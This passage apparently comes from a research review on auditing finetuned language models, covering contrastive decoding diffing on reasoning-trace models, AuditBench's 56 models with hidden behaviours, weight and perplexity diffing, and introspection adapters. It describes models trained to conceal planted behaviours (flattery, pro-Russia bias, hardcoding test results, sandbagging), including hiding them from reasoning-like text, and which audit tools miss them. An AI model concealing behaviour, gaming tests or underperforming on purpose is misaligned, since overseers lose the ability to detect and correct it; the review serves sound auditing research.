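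CDD has the opposite problem. All four plain models trained on a single dataset got full marks, so their trace-trained counterparts could only match them or do worse. The mixture was the only pair with room for a higher grade, and traces did raise it. If the plain models had been harder to audit, traces might have helped on some of the other datasets too.

A lower CDD grade also wouldn't show that the change was more diffuse, because Brzozowski and colleagues didn't measure how the change was spread over token positions, activation directions, weights or behaviours. Their comparison can test whether traces make an audit harder, but not whether a more diffuse change is the reason.

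### A harder marking scheme

The grader used different criteria for the two kinds of model. For the three datasets with two possible answers, they were roughly as follows:

| Grade | A description of a plain model had to give | A description of a trace-trained model had to give |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The two-way choice, the type of reasoning and the structure of the input, at least two of them exactly | The same, plus the reasoning traces, which had to be among the exact details |
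| 4 | The decision task and the general type of reasoning, at least one of them exactly | The same, plus a mention of the traces |
| 3 | The area of reasoning and the fact that the model makes decisions | The area of reasoning and the fact that the model writes reasoning or explanations |
| 2 | Only a very general area of reasoning | Only a general area of reasoning |

Suppose the agent wrote the same description for both CLadder models: yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in small invented worlds, with probabilities. This description would score a 5 for the plain model and lower for the trace-trained one.

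Brzozowski and colleagues report that the agent noticed the traces for COPA and the mixture but missed them for CLadder, Corr2Cause and TRAM. They attribute the lower grades to the missed traces. This seems to fit the results, since the two models whose traces the agent noticed both got a 5 and the other three scored lower.

However, the grader didn't apply the criteria strictly. A description that never mentions reasoning should score below 3, but CLadder and Corr2Cause got 4s and TRAM got 3s. The grader may have given credit for the rest of the description, or counted a vague phrase as a mention of reasoning. Brzozowski and colleagues printed full descriptions for only two of the ten models, the plain CLadder model and the trace-trained mixture, so readers can't check the descriptions that received these scores.

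If the grader took off one point for a missed trace, adding it back brings CLadder and Corr2Cause up to 5 and TRAM up to 4. The single datasets then average 4.75, compared with 5.0 for the plain models, and the whole difference comes from TRAM. The TRAM description may also have been weaker on the subject, or the grader may just have been harsher. This correction is rough because nobody has regraded the descriptions under a common scheme.

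The grading criteria may also have favored the trace-trained mixture. To get a 5, a description of the plain mixture had to name both the two-way and the multiple-choice formats, while a description of the trace-trained mixture had to mention the traces but was not explicitly required to name both formats. So the rise from 4 to 5 is no stronger as evidence that traces help than the other grades are as evidence that they hurt.

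Missing the traces is still a failure if the auditor wants to know the format of the data. It's also a little surprising, because Kocher and colleagues found "Hmm" and "Maybe" among the most boosted tokens in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces. But Brzozowski and colleagues used a different method, and the reasoning in their samples has a different style, closer to "the premise says" and "therefore".

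Every plain prompt also contained an instruction not to include any other text in the answer, which the trace prompts left out. This sentence was the same in every plain training example, so it was easy for a model to learn and for an auditor to spot. It appears almost word for word in all four samples that Brzozowski and colleagues printed from the plain CLadder model. The trace training examples also had a fixed phrase, "The final answer is", but it came at the very end of each one. A fairer test would use the same question text for both models and grade the subject, the answer format and the presence of reasoning separately.

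### Samples that may never reach the reasoning

The agent missed the traces in three cases, possibly because CDD often stops before the model gets to them. This explanation is an inference that Brzozowski and colleagues don't test.

Each CDD sample starts from a nearly empty prompt and ends after at most 300 tokens. Because the models were also trained to write the questions, a sample tends to begin with a question. The reasoning appears only if the model finishes the question and goes on to answer it.

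Corr2Cause samples rarely have enough room for reasoning. According to Jin and colleagues, the list of correlations averages 424 tokens overall and 435 for questions with six variables, which make up more than 95% of the dataset. A typical sample would therefore end while either model was still listing correlations, and the auditor would see much the same text from both. For questions with five variables, the list averages about 213 tokens, which leaves perhaps 50 tokens for a sentence or two of reasoning after the instructions and the causal statement.

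COPA is consistent with this explanation, since its questions are only a few lines long and the agent did notice its traces. The mixture is consistent too, since it contains both short and long questions. In one sample from the trace-trained mixture, the model writes a brief question about a time interval, lists three options, reasons badly about the times and finishes with "The final answer is".

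But that sample also counts against the explanation, because it looks like a TRAM question. If TRAM questions are often that short, 300 tokens should have been enough for the model trained on TRAM alone, but the agent missed that model's traces too. CLadder is in between, with questions ranging from two lines to a long paragraph.

Question length may not be the only obstacle to sampling the reasoning. Brzozowski and colleagues printed four samples from the trace-trained mixture, and two of them end without any reasoning. One of these is a COPA-style question of about 50 tokens that stops almost immediately after the instructions for answering. All four printed samples from the plain CLadder model also stop before giving an answer. In chat training, a marker usually closes the user's turn at this point, so a model that continues a question without the template may predict that marker and end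 the text there. Some samples would then stop before the reasoning however short the question was. With 50 samples per model, a few might still include reasoning, and whether the agent noticed them could be partly luck.

If this is right, CDD missed the traces because of how it collects text, not because finetuning hid anything. An auditor could allow longer samples and count how many reach "The final answer is". It would be even simpler to ask the finetuned model one of the questions from the samples, using the ordinary chat format. A model that has learned to reason before it answers would presumably do so, and the auditor would see the traces immediately.

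### Less practice on the questions

Traces could also weaken what CDD recovers by taking up part of the training loss. This too is an inference. Take an example with 150 tokens of question, 1 token of answer and, in the trace version, 200 tokens of reasoning. If every token counts equally, the question's share of the loss is

$$\frac{150}{150+1} \approx 99\% \quad\text{without the trace, and}\quad \frac{150}{150+1+200} \approx 43\% \quad\text{with it.}$$

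The plain model spends nearly all of its training learning to write questions, which is what it then does under CDD. The trace-trained model spends more than half of its training on text that may never appear in CDD's samples. Those samples could then reproduce the questions less exactly, leaving the agent with less evidence. Brzozowski and colleagues used an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so the question's share of the training probably matters more than the total.

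In practice, tokens don't contribute equally to the loss. The nonsense names and percentages in a CLadder question are hard to predict, so the question would probably account for more than 43% of the loss. The reasoning is also about the same subject as the question, so training on it should teach the model some of the same vocabulary.

The grades don't fit this explanation very well. A 200-token trace would reduce the question's share to about 20% for a 50-token COPA question, but only to about 70% for a typical Corr2Cause question. COPA's grade should therefore have dropped more than Corr2Cause's, but it stayed at 5 while Corr2Cause's fell by a point. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because trace lengths may differ between datasets and some loss of detail may not lower a grade of 5. The explanation could still account for part of the two-point drop on TRAM.

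This explanation suggests that it mattered a lot that the loss covered the question as well as the response. Many finetuning set-ups compute the loss on the response alone. In that case, the plain model in the example would learn from 1 token and the trace-trained model from 201. CDD might then recover very little about the plain model's questions, while the trace-trained model would have been trained on many pages of text about causes and probabilities. The result could easily reverse, with traces making the audit easier.

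### How much could be noise

The three gradings of each description almost always agree, which shows that the grader is consistent. Brzozowski and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the results are robust, but all three gradings in a cell concern the same description of the same trained model. They therefore don't show how much the result would change with a new description, new samples or a new training run.

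The tests on false facts suggest that the grades could change a good deal. When Brzozowski and colleagues replaced only the language model that wrote the descriptions, four more of the 20 models reached an average grade of 4. For one of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on cake facts, 12 individual grades ranged from 1 to 5. The average difference between plain and trace-trained models is less than one point, so variation of this size could create or hide it.

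The comparison also covers only five pairs of models. Three grades fell, one rose and one stayed the same. If traces made no difference, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least three of the four changes would go in the same direction 62.5% of the time.

Even repeated runs on this one Llama model wouldn't show how general the result is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two small models with seven techniques. How easily interpretability methods exposed the planted behaviour depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the original model and how the researchers generated the data. Much of the variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each organism showed the behaviour. Adding traces to a dataset also changes how the data is generated, which could affect an audit separately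 from any effect of the reasoning itself.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) likewise found that the training recipe affects which conclusions researchers can draw from a model organism. It recommends checking whether the organism has learned the intended behaviour, kept its general abilities, and still produces natural-looking outputs, including its reasoning. Brzozowski and colleagues report no such checks for the ten reasoning models, not even how accurately each one answers its own questions. If a trace-trained model learned less from its single pass through the data, that alone might make it harder to audit.

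Corr2Cause shows why accuracy alone might not be enough. Jin and colleagues found that finetuned models could do the task when the variable names and wording resembled those in the training questions, but failed when these changed. Such a model has learned the wording better than the causal reasoning. CDD recovers wording, so a top grade for the plain Corr2Cause model is weak evidence that an auditor could detect a real new reasoning skill.

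### Other matched comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment. A few other studies compare training with and without reasoning on the same tasks, but they don't audit the resulting models. Shah and colleagues measured overfitting in their work on written explanations. Kocher and colleagues had no version of their DeepSeek-trained model that had learned from answers alone.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) finetuned four small reasoning models on data with missing traces or with traces from a teacher model, and measured whether they still produced valid reasoning. The concern is that finetuning on bare answers can make a model stop reasoning explicitly. An auditor would easily spot that change, because the reference model writes out its reasoning and the finetuned model doesn't. So when the reference is a reasoning model, finetuning without traces may change the output format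 more obviously than finetuning with them, however easy or hard the subject of the finetuning is to detect. Brzozowski and colleagues started from a model that didn't already write out its reasoning, so their results don't cover this case.

In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) come closest to measuring a more diffuse change. They paired the same questions with bare answers, short reasoning or longer reasoning written by GPT-4o. For each version, they computed the gradients in every attention layer of ten models. These gradients determine how a training step would change the weights.

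Training on bare answers produced large gradients that varied sharply from layer to layer, while training on detailed reasoning produced small gradients of similar size throughout. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average difference in gradient size between neighbouring layers was 16 to 33 times as large with bare answers, depending on the dataset and the type of weight matrix. So training on detailed reasoning affects the layers more evenly, at least in relation to the loss per token.

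Some of this may be because Li and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens of the response. In a 200-token response, the gradients from separate tokens partly cancel out, which can't happen with a one-token answer. To check whether length alone explained the pattern, they trained on Wikipedia passages of different lengths, and the pattern didn't appear. But even the shortest passages were much longer than a bare answer, so the check doesn't cover the step from 1 token to 100. The gradients also don't show how evenly the finished model's weights have changed, or whether an auditor would find the change harder to read.

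Another of their results suggests that the changes from finetuning on traces are easier to read. Shuffling the bare answers so that every question had a wrong one changed the gradients little, but shuffling the sentences of the detailed reasoning between questions changed them clearly, especially in the early layers. The updates from detailed reasoning therefore depend more on what the response says, which might leave more information about the subject in the weights for an auditor to find.

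## Behaviours taught by description or by demonstration

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether the form of training data affects an audit. It uses 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviours, taught either with documents that describe the behaviour or with chat transcripts that demonstrate it. None of the training data contains reasoning traces. Most auditing methods found the behaviour more often in the document-trained models. A reasoning trace is also a demonstration, so this is weak evidence that traces make a finetune harder to audit. The evidence is weak because the documents and transcripts differed in much more than form, and one later method did at least as well on the transcript-trained models.

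### Fourteen behaviours, two kinds of data

Each model in the main test is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one hidden behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hardcodes the expected test results when given impossible programming problems.

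For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents for each behaviour, describing fictional evaluations in which researchers observed PRISM-4 showing that behaviour. The documents drew on about ten key facts, each of which had to state the behaviour explicitly.

For transcript distillation, the researchers told a language model to play a version of PRISM-4 that had the behaviour but never acknowledged it. The resulting 3,000 conversations included some borderline cases in which the behaviour shouldn't appear. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the finetuned model would act normally the rest of the time.

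Many of the resulting models confessed, or described their hidden behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on 9%. The difference isn't surprising, because the document-trained models were trained on thousands of descriptions of their behaviour. It's more surprising that the transcript-trained models sometimes described a behaviour that their training had only demonstrated.

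Because a model hiding a behaviour probably wouldn't confess so readily, the researchers then trained every model to conceal its behaviour. They collected confessions with an automated attack and had a language model rewrite them as innocent replies. They trained half of the models on the innocent replies with supervised finetuning (SFT). For the other half they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses both good and bad examples. The innocent replies were the good examples and the confessions were the bad ones. Fourteen behaviours, two kinds of training data and two kinds of concealment training give 56 models.

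### An investigator with ten guesses

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one of 12 extra tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another language model then judged whether any of the ten described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool, and the success rate is the share of runs with at least one correct guess.

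The test was lenient because the agent had ten guesses and only one had to be right. But the agent had to name a specific behaviour and the situation that brings it out, which is harder than naming the subject of the training data.

Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, document-trained models with SFT concealment, and in 22.2% on the hardest, transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. This 29-point gap overstates the effect of the training data, because the two groups also differ in concealment training. Among models with SFT concealment, the agent with chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models, and its success rate was only six or seven percentage points lower on transcript-trained ones.

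For some behaviours, the training data hardly affects detection. The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone, and it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across all four groups.

### Tools that suit documents

The gap is much wider with scaffolded text completion, the most successful tool. A helper model writes up to 100 openings of raw text, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", and the target model continues them without a chat template. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO concealment. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, so it averaged about 31% on the two transcript-trained groups.

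The tool probably works so well because it matches the training format. A model trained to write documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when continuing raw text, much as the models in the causal-reasoning experiment wrote exam questions under Contrastive Decoding Diffing. A transcript-trained model was trained to write only the assistant's side of a chat. So an auditor who fails with raw text can conclude that this tool doesn't suit the model, but not that the finetuning left no detectable changes.

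Another tool has the target model write the user's messages, which can reveal even training text that was excluded from the loss. The model trained on transcripts to flatter Anthropic researchers had learned to predict only the assistant's replies, but when the agent sampled user messages from it, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

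Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or altered activations. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

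On transcript-trained models with SFT concealment, the white-box tools changed the average by less than one point. With KTO concealment, they made the agent worse by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can lower the score because the agent wastes effort on it or misreads what it shows. For the model that hardcodes test results, one white-box tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. When given a simpler text completion tool without the helper model, the agent did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. These scores therefore measure a tool as used by one fairly weak agent, and a stronger agent might learn more from the same evidence.

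The first release of the benchmark also contained an error. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the text the model was meant to imitate was a user's message instead of a reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Other researchers' results from the original KTO models may not exactly match the new ones.

### Keeping one direction of the weight change

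None of the 12 tools is a model diffing method, so an auditor who also has the reference model can try more. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that simplifies the weight change until, ideally, only the hidden behaviour is left. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simpler ones. Each of these responds to a single input direction and pushes the output in a single direction, with a strength called its singular value. For a two-by-two weight change, this could look like

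$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4.5 & 4.5\\ 4.5 & 4.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{strength } 9} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{strength } 1}$$

Only the first part acts on the input (1, 1), which it turns into (9, 9), and only the second part acts on (1, −1), which it leaves unchanged. An auditor who keeps only the first part gets a model that responds to (1, 1) exactly as before but no longer responds to (1, −1).

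The auditor simplifies the change to every matrix that finetuning altered, adds the simplified changes back to the reference model, and asks the resulting model 15 questions designed to reveal its hidden behaviour. In one test on AuditBench, an investigator built on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts. The transcript result was no better than chatting with the unmodified model.

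The method's developers suspect that the strongest direction encodes the hidden behaviour and weaker ones encode the concealment, so that removing the weaker ones makes the model more likely to disclose the behaviour. One document-trained model, left intact, gave a bland answer about hedging too much. With only the strongest directions left, it said that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, which is close to its real behaviour of praising Anthropic researchers. But there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to sort behaviours by strength, and nobody has confirmed that it does.

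The developers also measured how concentrated the weight changes were, using a number called the stable rank. This is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{9^2 + 1^2}{9^2} \approx 1.01$$

A change with two equally strong parts would have a stable rank of 2. In the document-trained model examined most closely, most matrices had values between 1 and 2. Transcript-trained models tended to have higher values, so their changes used more directions. This is one of the few measurements of diffuseness in models that were also audited. As the claim predicts, the more diffuse changes were harder to read.

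However, diffuseness may not be the reason. Removing the concealment can at best restore the model to its state before concealment training, when the transcript-trained models confessed only about 9% of the time, so the method would struggle with them even if one direction contained the whole behaviour. The higher stable rank could also come from the training schedule. At eight examples per update, the documents provided 5,000 updates and the transcripts only 750, so concealment training may account for a larger share of the weight change in a transcript-trained model.

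The method also struggles when a model has learned many things at once. On the model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the investigator identified none of the beliefs from the strongest direction alone, and three from either the top two or the top three directions. It began to suspect that reward models were involved only when it had the top three directions.

Multi-step procedures may be even harder to reduce to one direction. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that when a 3-billion-parameter model learned such procedures through full finetuning, the strongest 128 directions accounted for only 42.5% of the weight change (measured by squared strength). In the two-by-two example, one direction accounts for 99%. But a change that no single direction captures could still be obvious in the model's text. The paper is also about how well models learn rather than how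 well auditors can read them.

### Text that surprises the reference model

Perplexity differencing looks for text that the finetuned model finds natural and the reference model finds odd. The perplexity of a text with *T* tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A model's perplexity on a text is higher when it gives the tokens lower probabilities. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives every token one twentieth.

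In perplexity differencing, the auditor takes about 10,000 three-token fragments of ordinary text and has the finetuned model continue each one normally for up to 100 tokens. The finetuned model and a reference model then score every continuation, and the auditor reads those with the largest gap in perplexity. For example, if a continuation praising Russian foreign policy has a perplexity of 2 in the finetuned model and 20 in the reference model, it ranks far above a polite greeting with a perplexity of about 3 in both. Contrastive Decoding Diffing instead exaggerates the difference between the two models while the text is being generated.

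In tests of this method on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the top 100 continuations revealed what the model had learned in the vast majority of cases. Some organisms were meant to show their behaviour only after a secret trigger, but often produced it without one. The method also brought out behaviour that was not in the training data, such as emergent misalignment, so it does more than recover memorised sentences. It worked nearly as well when an unrelated model from another developer replaced the exact reference model.

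On AuditBench, an agent given the top continuations succeeded 73% of the time on average and came close to a perfect score on document-trained models. Even with a perfect score on those, it would have needed to average at least 46% on transcript-trained models to reach 73% overall. That is clearly better than the roughly 34% that chat alone achieved on transcript-trained models with SFT concealment. Training on demonstrations therefore also leaves changes that show up in unrelated text, though apparently fewer or fainter ones than training on descriptions does.

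Perplexity differencing revealed nothing about the hidden behaviour of models that deliberately underperform on tests, and in one case it turned up a decoy instead, a habit of using double negatives. Deliberate underperformance and new reasoning skills both show in whether answers are right, so they have little chance to appear in a few lines of random text. On a model trained on reasoning traces, the method might turn up little more than the "Hmm" and "Maybe" that Diff Mining found.

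### Methods that learned from demonstrations

The advantage of document-trained models disappears with an auditing method developed mostly on models trained on demonstrations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, mostly on example replies. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each of these models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to any other finetune of the same original model and ask the finetuned model what it has learned.

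AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Scaffolded text completion reaches 58% on the corrected benchmark, so the adapter's lead may no longer hold. Two transcript-trained models that had never described their behaviour under questioning did so in 22% and 26% of answers once they had an adapter, which means their weights already contained the information. The adapter's main drawback is that it often makes a model claim behaviours it doesn't have.

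Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved this approach by averaging the weights of pairs of finetuned models, which gives the adapter more training examples. They tested it on the AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3 14B. The gains they report imply that the models correctly described their behaviour in 23% to 24% of answers in three of the four groups, including both transcript-trained groups. Document-trained models with KTO concealment did so in only about 9%. Boëlle and colleagues call this AuditBench's most challenging setting, but in AuditBench's own results, transcript-trained models with KTO have the lowest average.

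They suspect that the document-trained KTO models are too unlike the ones the adapter learned from. If so, a form of training data is hard to audit only when the method hasn't been prepared for it. An adapter trained on many trace finetunes might make new ones quite easy to audit, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Further finetuning can also expose behaviours that a model learned from transcripts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained the target model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the adapter's parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn the examples more readily than one that doesn't.

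This method worked on seven transcript-trained Qwen3 14B models with KTO concealment. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, they were replies that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The difference from the original Qwen model was clearest when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters could change. The result is good evidence that concealed, demonstrated behaviours leave a detectable change even when most of AuditBench's tools miss it, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and an auditor must already suspect a behaviour to test for it.

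### Unequal training data

The comparison between documents and transcripts is less fair than it first appears:

| | Documents | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per behaviour | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary chats among them | 0 | 3,000 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 750 |
| Text that the model learns to predict | The document | The assistant's messages |
| Is the behaviour named? | Yes, by design | No, by design |

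The document-trained models could be easier to audit because they were trained on over 13 times as many texts about their behaviour. It could also matter that half of the transcript data was ordinary chat, since Minder and colleagues found that mixing in the same proportion of unrelated text greatly weakened the signal in activations. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all the models show their behaviour more than the original Llama does, but they didn't match the strength of the behaviour between the two kinds of training data.

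Concealment training for every model included 1,000 transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, so that the model wouldn't lose it. The document-trained models therefore learned from demonstrations too, and AuditBench can't show how an audit would go on a concealed model that had learned the behaviour only from descriptions.

A cleaner experiment would match descriptions and demonstrations on tokens, training updates and the amount of unrelated text. It would also include transcripts in which the assistant names its behaviour, to separate the effect of demonstrating a behaviour from the effect of not naming it. AuditBench has no such models. Its results are consistent with demonstrations being harder to audit, but equally consistent with auditors doing better when the training data states the behaviour thousands of times.

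### What reasoning traces have in common with each

A reasoning trace can resemble either a description or a demonstration. Suppose a company wants its assistant to flatter users. It could train the model on documents stating that the assistant flatters people, or on transcripts in which the assistant calls a mediocre poem wonderful. A trace for the same reply might begin, "The user seems proud of this poem, so I should praise it before anything else." This demonstrates the behaviour but also states the rule behind it, which the model is trained to write in every example. If documents are easy to audit because they name the behaviour, such traces should make the audit easier than replies alone would.

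Other traces show a procedure without stating it. A worked maths solution might try small cases first and check the result at the end, with no explanation of why. An auditor would have to infer the habit from many examples, as with a transcript. So the AuditBench results suggest looking at how often the traces state what the auditor wants to find, rather than making a single prediction for all trace finetuning.

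Training on either of AuditBench's two forms of data also counts as plain finetuning, since neither includes reasoning traces. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write a trace by default. Qwen3 14B has a reasoning mode in which it can, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't describe training or auditing a target model with it switched on.

The closest they come to reasoning traces is a set of fake scratchpads. The automated attack used to extract confessions sometimes forced a reply to begin with text that looks like private reasoning, such as a line about a secret goal. The rewritten replies used in concealment training kept these openings but continued them harmlessly, which taught the models to keep their behaviour out of text that looks like reasoning. If someone switched on reasoning in one of these models and found nothing suspicious in the trace, this training could be why.

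## Where reasoning training changes a model

The claim assumes that learning to reason changes a model diffusely. Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly than audits, by examining the activations and weights of models trained to reason. Much of their work is about reinforcement learning, though, which usually leaves a large share of the weights unchanged, while finetuning on another model's reasoning changes almost all of them. Both kinds of training seem to build on abilities the original model already had, and an auditor could struggle to interpret such a change even if it's small.

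### Steering a base model to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests whether a base model already has the skills that a reasoning model uses.

To find those skills, the researchers collected traces that reasoning models wrote for 12,102 exam questions and split them into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each input from a few of them, in this case at most three. Such lists usually have thousands of entries, but the researchers allowed only 5 to 50, so each entry had to stand for a common kind of reasoning step. A language model then read example sentences and named each kind, for instance "Applying Known Formulas" or "Stating Intermediate Results". Ten to twenty kinds described the traces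 reasonably well.

Next, the researchers trained a separate steering vector to trigger each kind of step in the base model. Each vector made the base model more likely to write the sentence that the reasoning model had written at that point. They also trained a general vector on random stretches of reasoning to capture what all traces have in common, such as writing in the first person.

The base model then solved maths problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. At each token, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model's weights did not change. If this hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have had the skills and lacked only the ability to tell when to use them.

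The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave these results for MATH500, a set of competition maths problems:

| Base model | Reasoning model's training | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Traces | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Traces | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
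| Qwen2.5-14B | Traces | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Traces | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

The traces all came from DeepSeek R1. The model trained with reinforcement learning is QwQ-32B, and steering the base model closed 21 points of the 23-point gap between them.

A 2026 revision added more models trained with reinforcement learning, and its main conclusion changed. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning, on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens, but only about 11% for models finetuned on traces. The idea that a reasoning model mainly learns *when* to use its skills now fits reinforcement learning much better than trace finetuning. The 11% is far below what the first version reported for the two largest trace-finetuned models, which suggests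 the numbers depend a good deal on the set-up.

Timing may also matter less than the paper's title implies. The researchers tested the method for QwQ-32B with parts removed. The general vector, which is fixed and doesn't depend on timing, raised the base model's score to 76.8% on its own. That is 13.4 points of the full method's 21-point gain, or roughly two thirds. Adding the specific vectors at random moments raised the score to 77.8%, and adding them at the right moments raised it to 84.4%.

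The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) is good at finding fixed vectors, but an auditor would probably learn from this vector only that the model thinks aloud in the first person.

The reasoning model could influence the hybrid's answers in ways other than timing, because the program tried several steering strengths and kept the token with the highest probability under the reasoning model. The low score with random timing suggests that this selection didn't help much on its own, if the researchers also used it in that run.

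The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a rule for when to use many different skills would be hard to split into linear features, directions that each stand for one thing. The hypothesis makes sense because the decision to check a calculation might depend on how surprising the result is, whether the model has checked it before and how much of the problem is left. An auditor might find one direction for checking and another for applying a formula without finding the rule for choosing between them.

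### A direction that both models share

Finetuning on reasoning traces may be hard to imitate by steering because it changes how a model uses its existing activations. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this change in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on DeepSeek R1's traces. The evidence concerns backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

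The researchers collected 300 of the finetuned model's traces and used GPT-4o to mark where the model backtracked. They then averaged the activations from shortly before those points and subtracted the average over all the traces. The resulting vector worked best when the activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. So the activations seem to signal backtracking before the model writes "Wait".

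The researchers computed this vector from the finetuned model's activations and again from the base model's, using the same traces. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either vector made the finetuned model backtrack more often, but neither made the base model backtrack at all. The base model already represented whatever the vector stands for, and finetuning seems to have connected it to a new behaviour.

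This fits the finding that steering recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500 for the same pair of Llama models. If finetuning creates a new connection, adding a vector to a model without that connection won't do much.

It also suggests how a change could escape an audit of activations. If the original and finetuned models have the same activation along a direction at layer 10, subtracting one from the other gives zero, even if their later layers respond to that activation differently.

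A difference should appear once those later layers have responded. Ward and colleagues used the model's output layer to translate their vectors into words. The base model's layer-10 vector caused backtracking but didn't correspond to "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did correspond to such words, but were worse at causing backtracking. An auditor who compares later layers or output probabilities should therefore have a better chance of noticing the change. This fits the Diff Mining results, which included "Hmm" and "Maybe".

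This direction explains only part of how backtracking works, and the evidence comes from a single model. It was present in much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even adding random noise made the model write "Wait" more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions work together.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also reports that trace finetuning reuses what the base model already has. The researchers compared the base and finetuned models with a crosscoder, which builds a single dictionary of features for both. Finetuning adapted the features that the two models share for use in reasoning, and it suppressed features that only the base model had. The model didn't learn to reason when the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features,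 but it still learned when they blocked changes to the base-only features.

The suppression is useful to an auditor because it is a difference between the two models that is unrelated to the reasoning skill. The paper links trace finetuning to a severe loss of general performance, so an auditor might first notice a trace-finetuned model by what it has become worse at. A method that lists only the words a model has become more likely to write would miss this. The positive evidence for the reasoning features is modest, since steering base models with them improved performance by only 3.46%.

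### One direction per matrix

In the weights, trace finetuning can work with a surprisingly small change. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, finetuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of DeepSeek R1's traces, once with full finetuning and once with rank-1 LoRA. The LoRA version trained less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model contains. On three tests it still achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full finetuning:

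| Test | Original model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

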